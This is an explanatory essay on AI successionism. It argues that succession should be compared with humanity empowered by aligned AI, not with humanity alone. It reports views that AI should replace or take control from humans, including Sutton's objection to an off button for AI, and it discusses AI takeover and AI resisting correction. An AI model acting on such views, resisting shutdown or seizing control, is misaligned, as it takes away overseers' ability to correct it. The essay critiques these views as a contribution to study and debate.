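# Why the alternative to AI succession is humanity with aligned AI, not humanity alone

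## AI succession and the advantages claimed for it

AI succession is the replacement of humans by AI systems as the beings who decide how the future goes, whether or not humans survive. Successionism is the view that this would be good, or at least acceptable, with the right kind of successors. Roboticists and philosophers have discussed the idea since at least the 1980s. More recently, some people who build AI have come to support it, and they now hold meetings about it.

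One such meeting took place in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcaster, invited an audience to discuss the "worthy successor", his name for an AI so far beyond humans that humans would want it to take their place. Sigal Samuel attended and described the meeting in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and that there was "an option out there where AI is just a tool for us". Faggella called Carson brave for coming and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

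That exchange involves more than one human future. One could be called unaided humanity, in which people carry on without highly capable AI. Another, Carson's option, is AI-empowered humanity, in which humans keep the final say and use highly capable AI to learn, reflect, build and govern. Successionists usually argue by comparing a world of artificial minds with a human one, so it matters which human world they have in mind, and this differs from writer to writer.

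The audience in New York included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US AI policy. Afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that humans should merge with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution, and therefore humanity's. A researcher from a large AI company was content for humans not to survive, because AI systems had learned from human text and he thought the human spirit would therefore live on in them. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a sociological explanation for why such views cluster around AI labs. People who believe their work may be dangerous feel a strain, and a story in which building AI puts them on the right side of history relieves it. This would explain why successionism appeals to them without showing whether it is true.

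### Who decides, and who survives

Discussions of AI succession often conflate how humans lose control with what happens to them afterwards. Humans might give up control in a handoff, a deliberate transfer of most high-stakes decisions to AI. AI systems might take control by force. Or humans might lose it gradually as AI fills economic, cultural and political roles, a process researchers call gradual disempowerment. Each of these could, but would not necessarily, lead to human extinction.

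Handoff without extinction has real support in San Francisco. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reported after three weeks in the city that many people there regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One man who builds AI at a large laboratory told Teslo that he did not prefer permanent human disempowerment, but that it beat what he feared most, which was everyone dying. The blogger Scott Alexander is more welcoming, by the account that Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, gives of him: if a superintelligence of godlike intelligence and benevolence existed, people should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. (A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human.)

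The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues for a very different combination, extinction without force, in which people choose to have artificial descendants and the human species gradually dies out.

An aligned AI tries to do what the people it serves want, even if what they want is bad, so an AI aligned with a tyrant helps the tyrant. Successionists, as Samuel describes them in Vox, reject alignment as a goal. They argue that if AI systems could become morally better than humans, tying them to human values would hold them back. But many people favour both alignment and succession. The critical essay *Why I am not a successionist* objects that much of the AI safety community would endorse a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI replacing humanity.

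Émile P. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the word "successionism" obscures a larger group of people who reject replacement by separate machines but still want posthumans to take over from the biological species. These posthumans would be existing people who had merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Whether such a future counts as succession depends on whether an uploaded person is still human, and the authors discussed below disagree about that.

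### Moravec and Sutton: succession as the next stage

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known image in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which describes intelligent machines as the children of human minds rather than of human genes. He imagined capable machines working for humans, but only for a time. The machines would then leave to seek their own fortunes in the wider universe, and humans would fade away like aged parents. His argument rests on comparing machines free of biology with a species still bound to it. He also thought that people might escape the limits of biology by moving their own minds into machines, in which case some humans could be among the successors.

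Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is the most eminent active successionist. He helped found reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by trial and reward, and received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in March 2025. He set out his position in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession". According to Jack Clark's summary in *Import AI 340* (2023), Sutton expects machines to surpass humans and succeed them as the main drivers of progress, and thinks careful management of the transition could give humanity a "comfortable retirement".

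Sutton later gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

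The conclusion is succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans". All four steps are predictions, so they could be true whether the result was good or bad, and Sutton grants that it could be either. Patel accepted all four but still asked what kind of successors we would get. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were kin. He proposed treating AI as parents treat children, giving it good values without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on.

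Sutton's reasons for welcoming the change are separate from the four steps. He told Patel that the universe has passed from dust to stars, from stars to planets and from planets to life, and is now passing to designed beings. He calls humans, animals and plants replicators because they make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. In his view, designed minds, whose makers do understand them, can change faster and in more directions, and can design other minds. He thinks it is up to us whether to see these minds as offspring or as strangers. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a February 2026 talk, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and asks people to embrace it with courage and pride. According to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience in Singapore that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good".

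Sutton mostly compares this future with the present. He told Patel that the current state of the world is "pretty bad", that humanity's record is far from perfect, and that most people have no influence over nuclear weapons or nation states. He also has moral objections to the alternative in which humans keep AI under control. In a *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he likens AI systems to children and asks what parent would want a button to turn a child off. Asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a milder version of his view, in which some AI systems, though not self-driving cars, might be better regarded as citizens than as tools, and treating powerful ones as slaves would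 be unethical.

Two details make Sutton seem less opposed to human control. He told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. His conclusion also covers augmented humans, so if humanity used AI to enhance itself far enough, he would already count that as succession.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella defines a worthy successor as a being that exceeds the whole of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently)" moral value, in a passage Shaun Sutner quotes in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. The word "subsequently" makes greater moral value a consequence of greater powers. Faggella holds that creating such a being should be the "moral aim" of advanced AI, and that the test is whether one would gladly prefer it to humanity as the judge of where life goes next. That wording comes from a WIRED report on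 an earlier symposium, which the Center for Genetics and Society excerpts.

He also expects humanity to fade out soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans in all areas. He told Sutner's podcast that humans will probably have little control over this but might still arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

In New York he explained the moral side by comparing consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, which humanity is carrying for now. If AI could carry it much further, and have kinds of experience that humans cannot dream of, he suggested that humans should let it. He told the audience that people could keep asking questions that tie their moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes", or they could ask "cosmic" ones. He told the *Wall Street Journal* more bluntly that creatures with opposable thumbs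 will not be the "eternal locus" of all value and will until the end of the universe, a remark that Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats.

In these remarks, which mention chromosomes and thumbs, Faggella contrasts his successor with the human species as biology made it. He does not say there whether that species has powerful AI to use, but he wrote in his invitation to the earlier symposium that the event was about the posthuman transition and "not on AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity". So he knew of Carson's option well before Carson put it to him, and had excluded it from the agenda. He has since featured something close to it on his podcast, in an episode whose title, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, describes the successor as a whole civilisation with AI. In it he interviews Joe Carlsmith, who has written on AI alignment and the foundations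 of value.

### Shiller's case for replacement

Shiller made the most careful of these cases in his 2017 paper in the journal *Bioethics*. He assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant respect they choose, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out the defects that humans inherited from evolution, such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires. His third premise is that people should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those generations are.

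From there Shiller reaches what he calls the Artificial Replacement Thesis, which holds that when people can design artificial beings who would live much better than humans do and use resources more efficiently, humanity should bring about its own extinction and leave the resources to them. He rules out suicide and forcing the change on people who do not want it. Each generation could instead have artificial children in place of biological ones, or each could be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He also leaves open whether anyone has a duty to do this. Replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but individuals might keep the right to have natural children. He allows that a sceptic may read the paper as a reason to reject one of its premises.

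He explicitly compares human beings with artificial creatures living on the same finite stock of land, energy, materials and effort. He also considers humans improved by medicine and genetics, but argues that building good lives from scratch will most likely be easier than repairing a body that nobody designed for repair. He is willing to keep a small number of humans for the sake of diversity. He does not consider humans who stay as they are and have highly capable AI working for them.

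### What the successors would do better

These authors credit the successors with four advantages, and they do not all lean on the same ones.

Knowledge is the advantage closest to Sutton's own research. In his 2026 abstract, he argues that present AI learns from data that humans produced, while future AI will become much more powerful because it will learn from its own experience and so can continually acquire new knowledge. Faggella is more speculative, suggesting that a posthuman intelligence might visit parts of space that humans do not now understand, or escape into other dimensions.

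The second claim concerns moral reflection, which means examining and revising one's values in light of argument, evidence and experience. Vox treats moral superiority as central to successionism, and Faggella thinks a worthy successor must have wisdom as well as power. Shiller writes more about character than judgement. He observes that humans are aggressive, callous and arbitrarily biased against outsiders, but that intelligent beings need not have these traits. He argues that designers could make creatures that were rational, deeply caring and wise. Sutton, who doubts that there are values everyone can share, makes little use of this advantage.

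Advocates of AI succession make their grandest claims about space. Faggella speaks of an intelligence that could populate galaxies. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls a 2015 argument in which Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, told Elon Musk that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in "cosmic evolution" and accused him of "speciesism", an unfair preference for one's own species. Musk now sounds closer to Page. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humans. Some opponents of succession concede that AI would have the advantage in space. *Why I am not a successionist* prefers a future in which human descendants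 settle the planets, but accepts that they would do so more slowly than AI and with fewer "utils", or units of wellbeing.

Wellbeing, the last of the four advantages, depends on digital minds, which run on computers and may have experiences that matter morally. If such minds can be happy, designers could make them happier than humans, and computers might support far more of them on the same resources. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Faggella talks with John Koetsier about posthuman bliss in advanced simulations. How much the number of minds matters depends on one's ethics. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing across everyone who ever lives, so a future with ten times as many equally good lives is ten times as good. Shiller does not commit to this view. He says the reason to benefit future generations might be to create as many people as possible at the highest levels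 of wellbeing, to make whoever exists as well off as possible, or something else, and he wants his principle to hold in each case.

All of this assumes that AI successors would be conscious, and so able to be well off. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious, but warns that minds built by deep learning may not need consciousness. He would also want them to be many distinct individuals, and to care about art, philosophy and science. He expects almost any successor to study physics, since even an AI that wanted only paperclips would need it to build better paperclip machines.

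## How the choice of baseline changes the comparison

When Shiller, Sutton and Faggella compare successors with humans, AI usually appears on one side only. The argument against comparing futures in this way turns on the baseline, meaning the alternative future against which one judges a proposed future, and it is short:

1. A successor worth having would be a highly capable AI whose makers were able to shape its values.
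2. People who could build such an AI could also build highly capable AI that serves humans.
3. A fair comparison gives both futures the same technology, unless there is some reason why only one of them could have it.
4. So the right baseline for AI succession is AI-empowered humanity, not unaided humanity.

The fairness rule is ordinary good practice. A hospital comparing a new surgeon with the old one would not give a scanner only to the new surgeon, because if the new surgeon's patients did better, the scanner could be the whole reason.

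Most successionists, Shiller included, seem to accept that makers would have to shape their successor's values. The exception is Faggella, who appears to think that moral value follows from greater powers. If he is right, makers would not need to shape those values, and perhaps could not, so they might end up with a worthy successor and no way to get a helper. That would defeat the argument, but it is a strong claim because it has to hold for whatever AI people actually build.

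Developers who can build a good AI successor might not be able to build a useful AI helper. Doing what is good and doing what particular people want are different goals, and one could be harder to achieve than the other. A helper has to accept correction from people who are less able than it is, while an AI that cares only about doing good has a reason to resist when those people are wrong. Developers may learn to make AI wise and caring before they learn to make it accept human authority. But their techniques would have to be oddly specific to achieve the first and never the second.

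Sutton's moral objection is that humans should not have AI helpers, even if they could, because treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be wrong. If the helpers were conscious and suffered from their position, that suffering would count against AI-empowered humanity. But if Scott Alexander is right that minds built by deep learning may not need consciousness, humans might avoid the problem by using helpers that aren't conscious.

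### Separating the gain from AI and the gain from replacement

Let U be the value of unaided humanity, E the value of AI-empowered humanity and S the value of succession, all on one scale and by whatever ethics one prefers. Then:

S − U = (S − E) + (E − U)

This holds for any three numbers because the two E terms cancel. E − U is what humanity gains from having AI while humans keep the final say. Only S − E measures the effect of replacing humans, because it is what changes when AI takes over the decisions and the technology stays the same.

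Suppose that U = 10, E = 70 and S = 60 (the numbers here and in the table are invented). Succession then looks like a good choice because it is 50 points better than unaided humanity. But AI under human direction would be 60 points better than unaided humanity, so replacing the humans loses 10 points. The table shows the comparison for other values of E, with U and S unchanged.

| Value of E | S − U | Gain from having AI (E − U) | Gain from replacing humans (S − E) |
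|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| 40 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | −5 | 55 |

With E at 40, succession comes out ahead against either baseline, although more than half of its apparent advantage is still due to the technology. Changing the baseline therefore shrinks succession's advantage whenever AI does humans more good than harm, but it does not refute successionism. Whether any advantage remains depends on E, which the algebra cannot determine.

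If E is 5, humans would be better off without AI than with it, perhaps because a tyrant gains control of it. Comparing succession with unaided humanity then makes succession look worse than it should. A successionist who distrusts humans has no reason to resist the corrected baseline, since the more harm humans would do with powerful AI, the better succession looks by comparison.

Splitting a gain into parts can be arbitrary. If a farmer adds both water and fertiliser to a field, the share of the harvest credited to each may depend on which the farmer adds first. Here only one order is possible, because nobody can hand the future to AI before AI exists. AI might do its best work only once humans got out of the way, but the S − E term in the formula already includes that gain.

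E and S also have to be averages over the ways each future could go, and it is easy to cheat by leaving out the bad ones. Successionists cheat when they compare a successor that is worthy by definition with humans as they usually behave, because an attempt to build a worthy successor could produce an unworthy one. Their critics cheat if they define aligned AI as AI that brings about whatever people would ideally want, because that makes E higher by definition. On the ordinary meaning of alignment, E includes futures in which people want bad things and futures in which they try to stay in charge and fail.

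### What humans with AI could look like

E covers several arrangements, and some of them are worth much more than others.

The most cautious form of aligned AI is AI as a tool. The physicist Anthony Aguirre describes it in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, which argues against building superintelligence for now. He sorts AI systems by how autonomous, general and capable they are. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable but narrow, and he regards systems like it as among the least problematic. He thinks systems with two of the three properties need more care, and he would forbid, at least for a while, those that combine all three.

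For Aguirre, human control means that people are centrally involved in what a system does and don't delegate key decisions to it. When a system does act by itself, he thinks its makers should state the probability that it will fail and justify that figure, as engineers do in other fields where failure is dangerous. The best justification would be a mathematical proof that the system has some property, for example that a human can shut it down. Engineers can already prove such things for short programs, and he hopes that AI will help them do it for much longer ones. He would also build powerful systems out of several parts, none close to AGI, that work together in ways people can monitor.

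Aguirre thinks we should "give AI-empowered humans a go at the problem first", though he admits that cures for diseases would then take longer to arrive and that this delay is a real drawback.

A successionist could fairly reply that this breaks the rule about equal technology, since the successor gets superintelligence and the humans get only tools. If tools alone made E worth 40, then S, at 60, would be better. But Aguirre limits humans to tools because he thinks nobody can yet make a superintelligence safely, and that is equally a problem for anyone who wants to build a worthy successor. A developer who cannot tell what an AI will do cannot promise that it will be worthy. Neither side can count on superintelligence until that problem is solved, and then both can. Aguirre thinks people could build it later, when they know how to make it safe, whereas a disaster caused by rushing might be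 permanent.

AI could also be an adviser. Carlsmith suggested something like this in a podcast interview that Faggella released on 14 November 2025. Carlsmith was then a senior adviser at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, but spoke only for himself. According to Faggella's accompanying summary, Carlsmith imagines a civilisation guided towards greater wisdom, with AI as a set of tools that might help people become clearer thinkers, better philosophers and "truer to what is actually good". Faggella calls this framing rare among people who work on alignment.

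Carlsmith's civilisation is called a successor, but it belongs under E as long as humans have the final say in it. He and Faggella both want a better judge of where life should go next. Faggella would build one, whereas Carlsmith, as summarised here, would have people use AI to improve their own judgement.

Humans could go further and let AI make decisions that humans can reverse. A government might let AI run the electricity grid or set train timetables, while officials monitor the results and can overrule the AI. This is still AI-empowered humanity as long as officials can actually overrule it. It becomes a handoff if nobody can any more, whether because the law forbids it or because everyone who understood the grid has retired.

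How well delegation works depends on the character of the AI. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill described a range of possibilities. An AI at one end would be like a hammer, which does what its user wants, whether that is hitting a nail or somebody's head. An AI at the other end would have entirely its own goals, and might help if someone paid it or if it happened to want to. MacAskill thinks the interesting debate is about where AI should be between the two.

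The choice can raise or lower E. With an AI close to the hammer, the outcome depends entirely on the quality of what people ask for. An AI that refuses bad requests protects against bad people, but each refusal takes a little of the final say away from humans. Keep The Future Human puts its loyal assistants nearer to the hammer. They would have a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's duty to a client, to put their users' interests above those of the company providing the assistants, within limits set by how risky the use was.

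Finally, humans could enhance their brains or upload their minds to computers. If these people still count as human, then E includes human minds that could run on the same hardware as AI and use the same advances, and much of the supposed gap in ability between E and S disappears. If they count as successors, then S includes futures in which every living person carries on and nobody is replaced. How we classify them can therefore change whether E or S comes out better, even though nothing about the world has changed. It seems more natural to count them as human, at least when they are existing people who chose the change and still make the decisions.

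In all these arrangements humans decide how the future goes, but most of its inhabitants don't have to be human. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wants humans to stay in control for now. Yet in replies to Barnett (2023), in the thread *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, he said that in his ideal future very few resources would go to running "literal humans". Most would go to beings that have far better experiences or need far fewer resources to run. He would let everyone alive today live as long as they liked. By his own values, a trillionth of all resources would be enough for them and for the continuity of human civilisation, though he had some sympathy for a millionth or a thousandth.

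### What people who made the comparison concluded

Greenblatt and Barnett were mainly arguing about how much value the future would lose if AI took control of it. Greenblatt guessed that the future would keep 10 to 30% of the value it would have under human control. He guessed 50 to 90% if the universe were handed to aliens, and said he would be "pretty happy" with dogs carefully made as intelligent as humans. He rated the AI lower because he was imagining one that had *taken* power, not because it wasn't human.

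He used "takeover" to mean a coup or revolution, in which AI systems break the law or subvert the normal ways power changes hands. Their makers would presumably have tried to give them values that ruled this out. If the systems take over anyway, that attempt has failed in at least one important respect, and probably in others.

An invented example shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose 200 AI projects produce 100 systems with good values and 100 with bad values. If 5% of the good systems would seize power, perhaps to prevent some catastrophe, and 45% of the bad ones would, then 5 good systems and 45 bad ones seize power. That is 25% of all the systems, which matches Greenblatt's rough estimate of the chance of a takeover. Learning that a given system has seized power therefore lowers the chance that it has good values from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10.

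Barnett did not think a takeover would be strong evidence of bad values. He found the word "takeover" too vague, and asked whether Europe had taken over the world in the age of imperialism. Depending on the definition, he thought AI takeover was either almost inevitable and not inherently bad, or bad but not very likely. He also doubted that training rewards deception more than evolution and culture do. Humans mislead each other about their motives all the time, and what people say they would do as dictators may differ from what they would really do. He found it odd to trust aliens over AI, since AI learns from human data and humans will try hard to align it.

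That last point seems right, but it only concerns the starting odds. If four out of five projects produced good values, the same invented rates would leave about a 3 in 10 chance that a system which had seized power was good, which is better than 1 in 10 but still far below 8 in 10. To remove the effect, Barnett would need good and bad systems to be equally likely to seize power. That is hard to believe of a coup, but much easier to believe of the broad, gradual takeovers he also had in mind.

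Greenblatt asked him for numbers. Barnett replied with "compared to what?" and then, on 24 December 2023, scored four futures, adding that he had not thought much about the exact figures:

| | AI built tomorrow | AI built in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 100% | 50% |
| Unaligned AI | 15% | 25% |

Another commenter asked why a century's delay should halve the value of aligned AI. Barnett replied that he cares less about humanity as a species than about the people who exist now, their communities and relationships, their present values, and sentient life with positive experiences. Much of this would be gone in 100 years.

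Barnett is not attached to the human species, and he thinks a century's delay would lose half the value aligned AI could bring. Even so, he scores waiting the whole century for aligned AI at 50% and getting unaligned AI at once at 15%. This is relevant to people who would rush into succession because they dislike delay. But the scores don't directly compare E and S, because Barnett expects a benign AI takeover to be very likely even if alignment succeeds. Some of the futures he scores at 100% may therefore be ones in which AI decides.

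The comparison came up again in 2024 in the discussion thread *Eric Neyman's Shortform*. Neyman complained that people who work on alignment, himself included, had not thought enough about whether aligned AI would lead to a better world, by their own values, than unaligned AI. One reply, close to Greenblatt's position, compared human control "(or successors picked by human control)" with AI that had acquired most of the power.

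This commenter compared human control and AI control with a future under the commenter's own control. They guessed that human control would keep about two thirds of that future's value, and that control by an AI that had seized power would keep about a ninth. By these guesses, which the commenter called "incredibly unconfident", AI control is worth about 17% of human control, which is within the range that Greenblatt gave. The commenter rated human control highly because they expected that people will tend to reflect and grow wiser, and that those who don't will have little interest in using distant galaxies.

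The words in brackets matter a great deal for successionism because they put successors that humans pick on the *human* side of this comparison. The AI systems that score a ninth therefore exclude Shiller's artificial children, whom people would choose to have, and any worthy successor that people install after careful thought. The figures count against succession by force and against the indifferent sort of successionism that would accept any AI that happened to win. They also support a requirement about procedure that Greenblatt had stated to Barnett. He argued that anyone in sole control of the future does better, by their own standards, to think carefully about whom to defer to than to defer to someone arbitrary.

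People disagree even about which side is better. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* reports that Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, puts the chance that human-controlled AGI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AGI at only 52%. People who want to prevent suffering above all may fear what humans would do with the stars about as much as what AI would do with them. By contrast, another participant in Neyman's thread, who also gives some weight to suffering-focused ethics, guessed that a universe under misaligned AI would be worse than nothing. A person's ethics can change both the size and the sign of S − E.

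### When unaided humanity is the right baseline

U is sometimes the right alternative to compare with S. If humans could never stay in charge of highly capable AI, as Sutton's claim that the most intelligent things gain power over time suggests, AI-empowered humanity would be at most a short stage before succession. The lasting choice would then be between giving up advanced AI forever and letting it take over, so S − U would be the right comparison. Anyone who proposes a permanent ban on advanced AI is proposing U, and needs to compare it with both E and S.

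There is a reasonable case that U would be poor. Humans can hold only a handful of things in mind, and much of what a superintelligence could work out quickly would take them ages or be beyond them. A world without AI might also fall under a lasting tyranny. Much later, humanity might meet another civilisation that had built superintelligence, and would be powerless against it. But people with plenty of time, room to spread out, and the freedom to leave decaying institutions might slowly do much of what a superintelligence would have done for them.

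Successionists and people who want aligned AI without succession can both use all the gloomy points, because these are reasons to think that E − U is large. They show that giving up AI forever would be a great loss, but not that humans should give up control.

One opposing argument is that humanity might outdo its successors even without AI's help, because of the Lindy effect, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to last. The human line has survived billions of years of evolution, which may have given it traits that keep it going and that nobody has identified. A new kind of mind could lack these traits even if it were far more intelligent. If ants gained the intelligence of pigeons but lost their instincts to dig nests, lay trails and feed their young, they would soon die out. Similarly, an AI might change itself too readily and fall apart, or too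 rarely and stagnate, after removing the only other beings who could have fixed the problem.

This would favour humanity even for someone with no loyalty to the species. It is rather weak evidence, since the Lindy effect is crude and a superintelligence could study what it lacked in a way that no ant can. An AI in charge could also keep some humans around to supply knowledge it was missing. But if the fault were in its values, it might not want anyone to correct them, and humans could do so only if they still had the power. AI-empowered humanity would have both the inherited traits and the intelligence, so the argument favours E over S more strongly than it favours U over S.

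Some supporters of giving AI control do not compare it with unaided humanity. An argument for handoff published by the research group Forethought starts from the claim that the future is by default "likely to be highly suboptimal", so a handoff "must only beat the alternative". The alternative here is what humans would probably do, and a forecast of that has to include whatever AI they would have. This is a fair way to argue for succession, because it directly challenges the value of E. In the earlier example, it means arguing that critics who put E at 70 have described what humans could do with AI, and that what humans would actually do is worth less than 60.

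## Whether humans with AI could choose succession later

So far E has been a single number. But part of the value of AI-empowered humanity comes from the choices it could still make, including succession. Humans with capable AI could spend a century studying possible successors and then install the best one, whereas a successor that took over first might never let them change their minds. This case for waiting rests on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

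### Christiano's reason to prefer aligned AI

In a 2018 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano took seriously the idea that an AI that isn't aligned with humans could still be morally valuable. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction 0, a good successor must be worth at least 90. He was thinking mainly about what the AI would do with the rest of the universe, and less about what would happen to people on Earth.

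Christiano thought some unaligned AIs would pass, partly on the basis of a thought experiment he admitted was "completely insane". In it, people simulate evolution on a computer until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than their own, then hand the real world over to that civilisation. If every civilisation did this, each would in effect exchange its world for another, and none would need to run a 10% risk of extinction. A selfish civilisation could take a new world without giving up its old one, so each civilisation would first test whether the one it had simulated would make the same trade. One reader objected that people know so little about how alien societies work that predicting their behaviour might be as hard as aligning an AI. Anyone who plans to inspect possible successors and pick a good one faces a similar difficulty.

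Christiano concluded that even people who knew how to build an AI that was probably a good successor should strongly prefer an aligned one. Aligned AI would let them keep working out what kinds of life and what kind of world they want, and he saw no sign that anyone would have satisfactory answers before AI arrived. If they later decided that artificial minds should fill the universe, aligned AI could help bring that about. Christiano pointed out that both sides may eventually want such a universe. They disagree about whether to hand it to whatever AI people can build today or to think first.

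Christiano also distrusted the feelings that make people want to hurry. Like Sutton, many people think of AI systems as children who should be free to live as they choose. He thought it just as accurate to compare them to companies, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit, or a distorted version of it. A conscious AI might deserve kindness and still want things that would make the future terrible. Developers may also learn to make AI that is better than humans at seeming human, and then anyone who doubted its goodness would seem cruel.

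The argument assumes that people can build aligned AI. If that proved too hard, Christiano thought building a good successor was a plausible plan B, because it is a separate problem that could be much easier or much harder than alignment. He guessed that this plan could recover 25% of the expected value that people would lose by building unaligned AI, though he said that more thought might move the figure to 0% or above 90%.

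### What waiting is worth

An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a future in which humans keep the final say for good is worth 70, and a successor would be worth either 100 or 20 with equal chance, but nobody yet knows which. Handing over at once is then worth 60 on average.

Now suppose that humans wait, that study reveals which kind of successor they would get, and that if the news is good they act on it with probability r. If the news is bad, they carry on and keep their 70. Then:

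Value of waiting = ½ × 70 + ½ × (100r + 70(1 − r)) = 70 + 15r

Waiting is worth more than 60 whatever r is. E includes anything humans later choose to do, so in this example it ranges from 70, if they would never act on good news, to 85, if they certainly would.

Someone with a lower opinion of humans gets a different answer. If they set H at 40, waiting is worth 40 + 30r, which exceeds 60 only if r is above two thirds. The table shows the results for other values of H.

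| Value of H | Value of waiting | When waiting beats handing over at once |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 + 15r | Always |
| 50 | 50 + 25r | r above 40% |
| 40 | 40 + 30r | r above 67% |
| 30 | 30 + 35r | r above 86% |
| 20 | 20 + 40r | Never |

As H falls, the option is worth more, but it also has a larger shortfall to offset. When H is 20, humans do no better than a bad successor, so handing over risks nothing.

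Economists apply the same reasoning to investments, and to land that developers cannot restore after building on it. *Option value, an introductory guide* takes an example from a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now, and from next year it will sell for either $300 or $100 forever, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so the firm should wait, even though it gives up this year's sale.

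The guide also distinguishes two quantities that people call option value. Quasi-option value is how much the chance to learn adds to the value of holding back, compared with holding back and never acting. Real option value is how much better holding back is than acting at once. In the succession example with H at 40, the quasi-option value is 30r, which is positive whenever r is above zero. The real option value is 30r − 20, which is negative when r is below two thirds. Waiting can therefore preserve option value in the first sense even when humanity should act at once.

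Humans could also misread the evidence and install a bad successor. If m is the probability that they accept a successor when it is bad, and H is 70, waiting is worth 70 + 15r − 25m. Suppose they would accept 50% of good successors and 40% of bad ones. Waiting is then worth 67.5, which is better than handing over at once but worse than the 70 they would get with no option to hand over. One commenter on the essay *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* warns that keeping options open also brings "option disvalue", such as the option of losing control.

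### Whose choice it would be

In 2024, people argued about what amounts to r, without calling it that. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, claimed that total utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer aligned AI to unaligned AI. A commenter answered that they should still support work on alignment, and perhaps a slowdown in AI development, to preserve option value. If AI systems turned out to matter morally and would do good by spreading through the universe with rather unhuman values, humans could in principle still let them spread.

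Barnett replied that this arbitrarily privileges the values of the human species. He also denied that delay is a neutral choice, arguing that the present generation will lose control either way. In his view, its members can die of old age and leave the world to the next generation of humans, or they can develop advanced AI, which might replace them but might also let them live much longer and put their own values into effect.

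Barnett's point about delay is a serious argument against pausing AI. He cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which people weigh the benefits of AI against the chance that it kills everyone. If extra wealth keeps making people better off, they may accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit levels off quickly, they accept very little risk, unless AI would also help them live much longer, in which case they may again accept a large risk. Barnett himself guesses that delaying AI is probably bad for people alive today if the chance of extinction or something similarly bad is below one in three.

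But people who delay succession need not delay AI. AI-empowered humanity could have the new medicines and the wealth while it decided, so today's adults need not die of old age waiting. Humanity would lose the extra good that a successor would have done in the meantime. If a successor would last for billions of years, losing a century of that good would be a small loss, unless the successor would have used the century to do something that nobody could do later.

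Barnett's complaint about human values is more fundamental because it concerns r. Another participant restated it more exactly, saying that keeping the choice open is valuable from your point of view only to the extent that humanity, meaning whoever controls the resources, will see things roughly as you do and choose reasonably. Barnett accepted this summary. He expects humans to spend their wealth mostly on their own consumption and notes that few of them are utilitarians, so he has reason to expect a low r by utilitarian standards.

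Once the dispute is about r, the charge of arbitrariness is weaker. The option has value if humans would be more likely than the successor to notice and correct a mistake, even if human values aren't special. Barnett could answer that unaligned AI could also reflect, and he does think it would share many human moral concepts because developers train it on human data. The two sides would then need to compare how humans and AI systems respond to moral arguments, which is a factual question.

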